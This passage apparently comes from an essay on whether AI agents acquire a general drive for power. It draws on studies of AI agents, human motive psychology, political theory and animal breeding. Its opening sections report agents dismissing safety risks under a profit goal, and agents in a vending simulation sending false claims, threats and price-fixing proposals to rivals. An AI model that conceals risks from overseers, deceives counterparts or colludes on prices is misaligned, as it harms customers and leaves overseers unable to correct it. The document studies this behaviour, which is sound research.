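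The effect of the profit goal depended on the model, which the average doesn't show. OpenAI's o4-mini dismissed risks 20.7 points more often under the profit goal, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rate didn't change. So a firm that tested only one of these models would reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

So's study measured the dismissal of risks rather than power-seeking, and an assistant that keeps quiet about injuries gains nothing for itself. The result still matters for oversight, because a board can't correct problems it never hears about. A purchasing agent told to maximise margin might likewise fail to mention a dangerous supplier, even if nobody had trained it to compete. According to So, the dismissals reflect more than obedience to the prompt, because an equally forceful instruction to pursue safety made no difference to them. That argument is weaker than it looks, because the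 prompt already contained company policies on raising safety concerns, so a further instruction may have added little.

### Traders who run low on stock

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting much closer to the purchasing agent's. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models, usually four, each run a vending-machine business at the same location for a simulated year. They set prices, order stock and email one another, and each is scored on its own profit. Their instructions contain no rules on honesty or collusion. Over 20 simulations, 13 models sent 2,583 emails, of which 12.6 per cent contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to fix prices. False claims made up about two-thirds of these misaligned emails.

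The odds that an email would be misaligned in any of these ways were 1.58 times as high when an agent's stock was in its lowest quarter. An agent that otherwise sent such emails 10 per cent of the time would then send them about 15 per cent of the time. The ratio was still 1.51 when Li and colleagues compared each agent only with itself at other times, so the difference doesn't come merely from worse models running out of stock more often. But with judges from two other companies, the ratio fell to between 1.3 and 1.4 and was no longer statistically significant. Falling revenue had no detectable effect, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out even a doubling of the odds.

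The trading partner's behavior mattered at least as much. If one of the partner's last five emails had been misaligned, the odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high.

The false claims may not have been lies. In the 131 cases where the sender's reasoning was available, the main judge found no explicit intention to deceive. The agent could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against its bank records, and in most cases it had read those records within the previous day. Running low on stock may therefore make an agent careless rather than deliberately deceptive. However, the summaries of reasoning are incomplete, and they did reveal deliberate misrepresentation in 69 emails that had looked innocent.

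A model's developer was a poor predictor of how the model traded. Rates of misaligned email varied more than four times as much between models from the same developer as between developer averages, though the number of emails per model was sometimes small. In Affonso's games, by contrast, the developer was the best predictor of cooperation. If one stable character governed behavior in both settings, models should have grouped by developer in both.

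A single trait could still look different in two settings, and Claude Opus 4.6 may be an example. It cooperated more than any other model in the games, and in the vending simulations most of its misaligned emails proposed price-fixing to rivals. In one, it suggested to a competitor run by Gemini 3 Pro that they align their prices to keep margins healthy for everyone. A readiness to work with any counterpart would explain both results, since it benefits both players in the prisoner's dilemma but harms customers when the counterparts are competing vendors.

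## What is known about people and animals

Psychologists have been measuring people's desire for power since the 1950s, with mixed results on whether it is a general trait. The idea that it is one comes from watching people, such as someone who tries to run the office, the sports club and the family holiday in much the same way.

### The need for power

The American psychologists David McClelland and David Winter measured motives by asking people to write stories about ambiguous pictures, such as one of a ship's captain talking to a man in a suit. Trained coders count how often the characters control, persuade or impress others, act forcefully, or give help that nobody asked for. The resulting score measures the writer's need for power, which is roughly a recurring wish to have an impact on other people. This isn't quite the same as wanting resources or position, so a miser could score far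 lower than a teacher who longs to shape her pupils.

People who score high on this test take more conspicuous risks, have more successful careers, rise further in large companies and are more sexually active. Some also drink heavily or behave aggressively. Writing a story about a ship's captain has nothing to do with getting a promotion, so these correlations are probably the best evidence that people have something like a general wish for power.

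But these findings come from separate studies, so they don't show that the same people do all these things. Winter found that high scorers with a strong sense of responsibility tended to hold office, while those without it were more likely to drink and fight. At the telephone company AT&T, McClelland and Richard Boyatzis found that a fairly strong need for power, together with self-restraint and a weak need for friendship, predicted promotion over 16 years, but only for managers in non-technical jobs. How people act on the motive therefore depends on the rest of their character and on their job.

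The measure is only moderately stable, as scores taken eight months apart have correlated at about 0.55. Scores also depend on the picture. In *Assessment of Implicit Motives With a Research Version of the TAT*, Schultheiss and Brunstein had 428 people write stories about six pictures, and the pictures differed strongly in the motives they brought out. Story scores barely correlate with questionnaires that ask people directly how much they want power. If language models resemble people in this respect, the preferences they state may reveal little about what they will do.

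Researchers also distinguish between gaining status through dominance, which relies on force and intimidation, and through prestige, where people willingly defer to someone whose skill or knowledge they value. In 2013, Joey Cheng and colleagues had small groups of strangers solve a problem together, and people who used either approach gained influence over their group. The difference matters for step 5 because someone who wants prestige needs other people's respect, and so has more reason to accept their correction than someone who relies on dominance.

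### How consistent people are

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when the children thought nobody would find out. They could, for example, change their answers while marking their own schoolwork, or keep a coin from a puzzle box. Correlations between the honesty tests averaged about 0.23, so a child who changed answers was only slightly more likely than others to take the coin. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was mostly a set of specific habits.

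Walter Mischel made the same criticism of personality research as a whole in 1968. He argued that the correlation between what people do in one kind of situation and what they do in another seldom exceeds about 0.3. A correlation of that size accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation between people.

Seymour Epstein and others replied that single acts are poor measures, because tiredness, luck and misunderstanding affect each one. Averaging over many acts removes much of this noise. If every pair of tests correlates at r, the averages of two separate sets of k tests correlate at

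k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With r = 0.23 and k = 10, the result is 0.75. So the same children can look inconsistent from one act to the next but quite consistent over ten. Averaging doesn't make the next act much easier to predict, though. On the same assumptions, a child's average over ten tests correlates with an eleventh test at only 0.42. A firm that asks its purchasing agent to give up the accounts is likewise trying to predict a single act.

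Averages can also hide differences between settings. If we watched a man on 60 evenings at home, his average behavior over the first 30 would probably be close to his average over the rest, even if he behaved very differently at work.

Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright studied this more closely at a children's summer camp. They recorded how each child reacted when other children teased or approached them, and when adults praised, warned or punished them. Some children were aggressive mainly towards other children, others mainly when an adult warned them, and these patterns tended to last through the summer. The children's dispositions were lasting but depended on whom they were dealing with. An agent could similarly be ruthless with suppliers but obedient to the finance department.

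### Whether power converts

Suppose a man makes a fortune, buys a newspaper and then runs for office. He may have a general appetite for power, or he may only want a lower tax on his factories and have noticed that money buys publicity and publicity wins votes. In a society where one form of power converts easily into another, someone with a single narrow aim can seem to want every kind of power, so seeking several kinds doesn't show that a person has a general desire for power.

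Russell (1938), in *Power*, treated power as the basic concept of social science, much as energy is the basic concept of physics. Its forms include wealth, armaments, civil authority and influence on opinion, and he held that none of them is the source of the rest. He thought power passes continually from one form into another, as when a government uses soldiers or money to spread propaganda. Even in physics, an engine can't turn all its heat into work, and the comparison with energy doesn't establish how much power is lost when it changes form.

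In *Who Governs?*, Dahl (1961) studied this question in New Haven, Connecticut. The city's 50 largest property owners, fewer than one taxpayer in 1,600, held nearly a third of its assessed property. Before 1840, a small group of patricians had combined wealth, education, social standing and public office, which Dahl calls cumulative inequality. By the 1950s, he argues, the inequalities had become dispersed, so people rich in one resource were often poor in another. Industrialists had taken over much of the wealth, and politicians from immigrant families had the votes.

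According to *Democracy's Power Structure*, a review of Dahl's book, he traced who had started or blocked proposals in party nominations, urban redevelopment and public education between 1955 and 1959. He found mostly different leaders in each area, with the mayor as the main link between them.

Even in Dahl's account, people could use some kinds of power to gain others. Politicians used their popularity to win office, which gave them legal authority and city jobs to hand out, and they used these to influence decisions. Using one kind of power to gain another also became easier within a few years, under the same laws. Before 1953, the leaders in each area mostly kept to their own affairs, but Mayor Richard Lee then built a coalition that spanned the areas.

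Domhoff, in *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, argues that Dahl underestimated how much privileges overlapped. Dahl had compared 231 families who attended a debutante ball with 238 business leaders and found only 24 people in both groups. Domhoff instead identified the upper class by membership of three social clubs. Of 319 directors and law partners in the local business network, 56 per cent belonged to at least one of the clubs, as did 24 of the 25 directors of the city's largest bank. These numbers measure club membership, not control over schools or nominations, so they don't refute Dahl's findings about decisions. Stronger evidence against those findings comes from Dahl's own interviews, in which an official of the redevelopment agency said that nothing got done in New Haven without the approval of that same bank.

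Baldwin (1979), in *Power Analysis and World Politics*, goes further than Dahl and argues that political power has no equivalent of money. The owner of an oilfield can easily exchange it for a factory, but a country with a nuclear deterrent can't exchange it for leadership of the Third World. Baldwin suggests that when a strong country fails to get its way, it may have had the wrong resources for that contest, "a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker", though observers tend to blame weak will or poor tactics. An asset in one contest can even be a liability in another, as it would be for a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with nuclear attack.

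Baldwin accepts that some resources are easier to convert than others. He expects money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats or promises to be useful in most situations, though money is far more widely useful than the rest. He advises assuming that a resource works only in its own setting until there is evidence that it works elsewhere.

An AI agent in business would handle money and information, which are among the most convertible resources on Baldwin's list. The purchasing agent could use spare funds in almost any plan, but its password works only on the ordering system, and a reputation for bluffing suppliers might lead the finance department to watch it more closely. None of this shows whether the agent wants anything from the finance department. Convertible resources make a general appetite for power more dangerous, but they also give an agent that lacks this appetite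 more reasons to collect them.

### Selecting for one trait and changing another

If competition favours selfish AI systems, as Hendrycks argues, it could also change traits that nobody selected, as breeding does in animals. Animal genetics has a formula for the size of such a correlated response (CR). If breeders select only on trait X, the expected change in trait Y in one generation is

CR_Y = i × h_X × h_Y × r_A × σ_Y.

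The selection intensity, i, is the number of standard deviations by which the chosen parents' average for X exceeds the population average. The terms h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities. A trait's heritability is the share of its variation that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. The genetic correlation, r_A, measures how closely the inherited tendencies towards X and Y are correlated, on a scale from −1 to 1. The standard deviation of Y in the population is σ_Y.

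The formula above comes from multiplying two quantities. Selection changes X by i × h_X² × σ_X, and for each unit of inherited change in X, the inherited part of Y changes by r_A × (h_Y × σ_Y) / (h_X × σ_X). The response in Y can be positive, negative or zero, according to *Lecture 6*, a set of course notes on selecting for several traits.

Suppose breeders keep roughly the best fifth of the animals, which gives i = 1.4. Let both h terms be 0.6, σ_Y be 1 and r_A be 0.5. Then

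CR_Y = 1.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25,

so Y rises by a quarter of a standard deviation per generation although nobody selected for it. If r_A is 0, the result is 0, and stronger selection makes no difference.

For the argument about AI, let X be success against suppliers and Y be resistance to overseers. Step 3 is then the claim that r_A, the correlation between these two traits, is well above zero. Evidence of fierce competition is relevant only to i, the intensity of selection.

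Measured genetic correlations vary widely. In figures that Macmillan reproduces from a genetics textbook, weight gain in pigs has a correlation of 0.69 with feed efficiency and 0.13 with back fat. Larger chickens lay larger eggs (0.42) but fewer of them (−0.17). In cattle, milk yield and butterfat percentage have a correlation of −0.38. ICBF's *genetic correlation* (2015), written for dairy farmers, gives a similar −0.3, so bulls whose daughters produce a lot of milk often have daughters with low-fat milk. With r_A = −0.38, the example above gives a fall of 0.19 instead of a rise of 0.25.

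Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966), in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection*, write that selecting on one character almost always changes others. So it would be surprising if training agents to win had no side effects. But nobody could have predicted from a chicken's appearance that selecting for size would produce larger but fewer eggs, and we are no better able to predict whether r_A for bargaining and obedience is positive or negative.

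### Foxes, spiders and sticklebacks

The best-known experiment on correlated responses began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started breeding silver foxes for tameness. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports that he began with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. In each generation, only foxes that approached people in a friendly way could breed, about 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females. *The domestication of the larynx* reports that within six generations some foxes had white spots, floppy ears and curly tails, none of which the team had selected for. Researchers later bred wild-caught rats for tameness and also found changes in behaviour, physiology and brain chemistry that they had not selected for.

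Critics doubt that selection for tameness produced all of this. *Human Social Evolution* notes that breeders had already kept the foxes' ancestors in captivity for about 50 years. Many of these ancestors came from Canada, where farmers on Prince Edward Island had bred foxes for their fur and their ability to reproduce in captivity, according to *Fear and Foxes*. Kathryn Lord and colleagues argue that the spots and floppy ears were present before 1959, and that a small group of unusually friendly founders could have carried such traits by chance. They also found no species that met their criteria for a "domestication syndrome", a standard set of changes that comes with tameness.

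Defenders reply that finding the syndrome in the founding foxes hardly shows that it doesn't exist. That reply is fair, but it doesn't show that breeding for tameness caused the changes. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (2023) accepts that domesticated animals share some changes and attributes them to disrupted reproduction. *The taming of the neural crest* finds that most domesticated mammals have only some of the syndrome's features.

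The hormonal evidence is stronger. *Being a Dog* reports that tame foxes had much less cortisol, a stress hormone, in their blood than foxes in a comparison group. Lower cortisol is also easier to link to tameness than the changes in ears and spots are, because a fox that is less easily frightened will be calmer around people.

The result Belyaev aimed for may be the most relevant one to the argument about AI. He selected foxes by how they treated the people in charge of them, and within several generations he had foxes that sought human company. An experiment closer to step 3 would breed foxes for beating other foxes in fights over food and then test how they treated their keeper.

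A behavioural syndrome is a correlation between how individual animals behave in different situations, such as feeding and mating. Chadwick Johnson and Andrew Sih found one in a North American fishing spider. Females that attacked prey most eagerly were also more likely to kill males that came to mate. The eagerness that helps a female catch food can also leave her without a mate. This is about the clearest case in animals of a successful tendency carrying over to a setting where it does harm.

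Other syndromes depend on the environment. Alison Bell and Sih tested young sticklebacks, a small fish, for boldness near a predator and aggression towards other sticklebacks. The two traits were unrelated until they let trout hunt the fish. Among the survivors, bolder fish were also more aggressive, partly because the trout had eaten fish with other combinations of the traits and partly because the survivors had changed their behaviour. Training might similarly link bargaining and resistance, or separate them, depending on which combinations it rewards.

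### Where the comparison with models breaks down

Breeding selects whole animals, so a fox chosen for tameness may pass on any gene it carries. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of one network directly. A single network has no heritability and no population of parents from which to calculate a genetic correlation (r_A), so the breeding formula can't give a number for it. The nearest counterpart to r_A is the overlap between two gradients, which determines how much an update on one reply changes another. Like a genetic correlation, this overlap can differ from one pair of behaviours to the next and can change over time. The breeding formula fits somewhat better when firms choose among many finished models and build new ones from the ones they pick.

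Developers can also train on both traits at once. Breeders also select for both, by keeping only animals that score well on each, but they have to wait for such animals to be born. A developer who wants an agent that bargains hard and hands over its accounts can write examples of both behaviors and train on them in the same week.

In animals and people, the body also links behaviour across settings. The same stress hormones act when a fox meets a keeper and when it meets a rival, and hunger makes many animals bolder about almost everything. A language model has no such chemistry, but shared weights link its behaviour across settings, and much of what those weights encode comes from human writing.

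That writing isn't a fair sample of how people behave. Hartshorne and May's children were honest in one test and dishonest in the next, but a villain in a novel usually cheats his partners, bullies his servants and plots against the king. If models learn about character from such stories, they may come to treat people as more consistent than they are. A model trained to scheme in one setting could then scheme more in other settings than a person with the same experience would.
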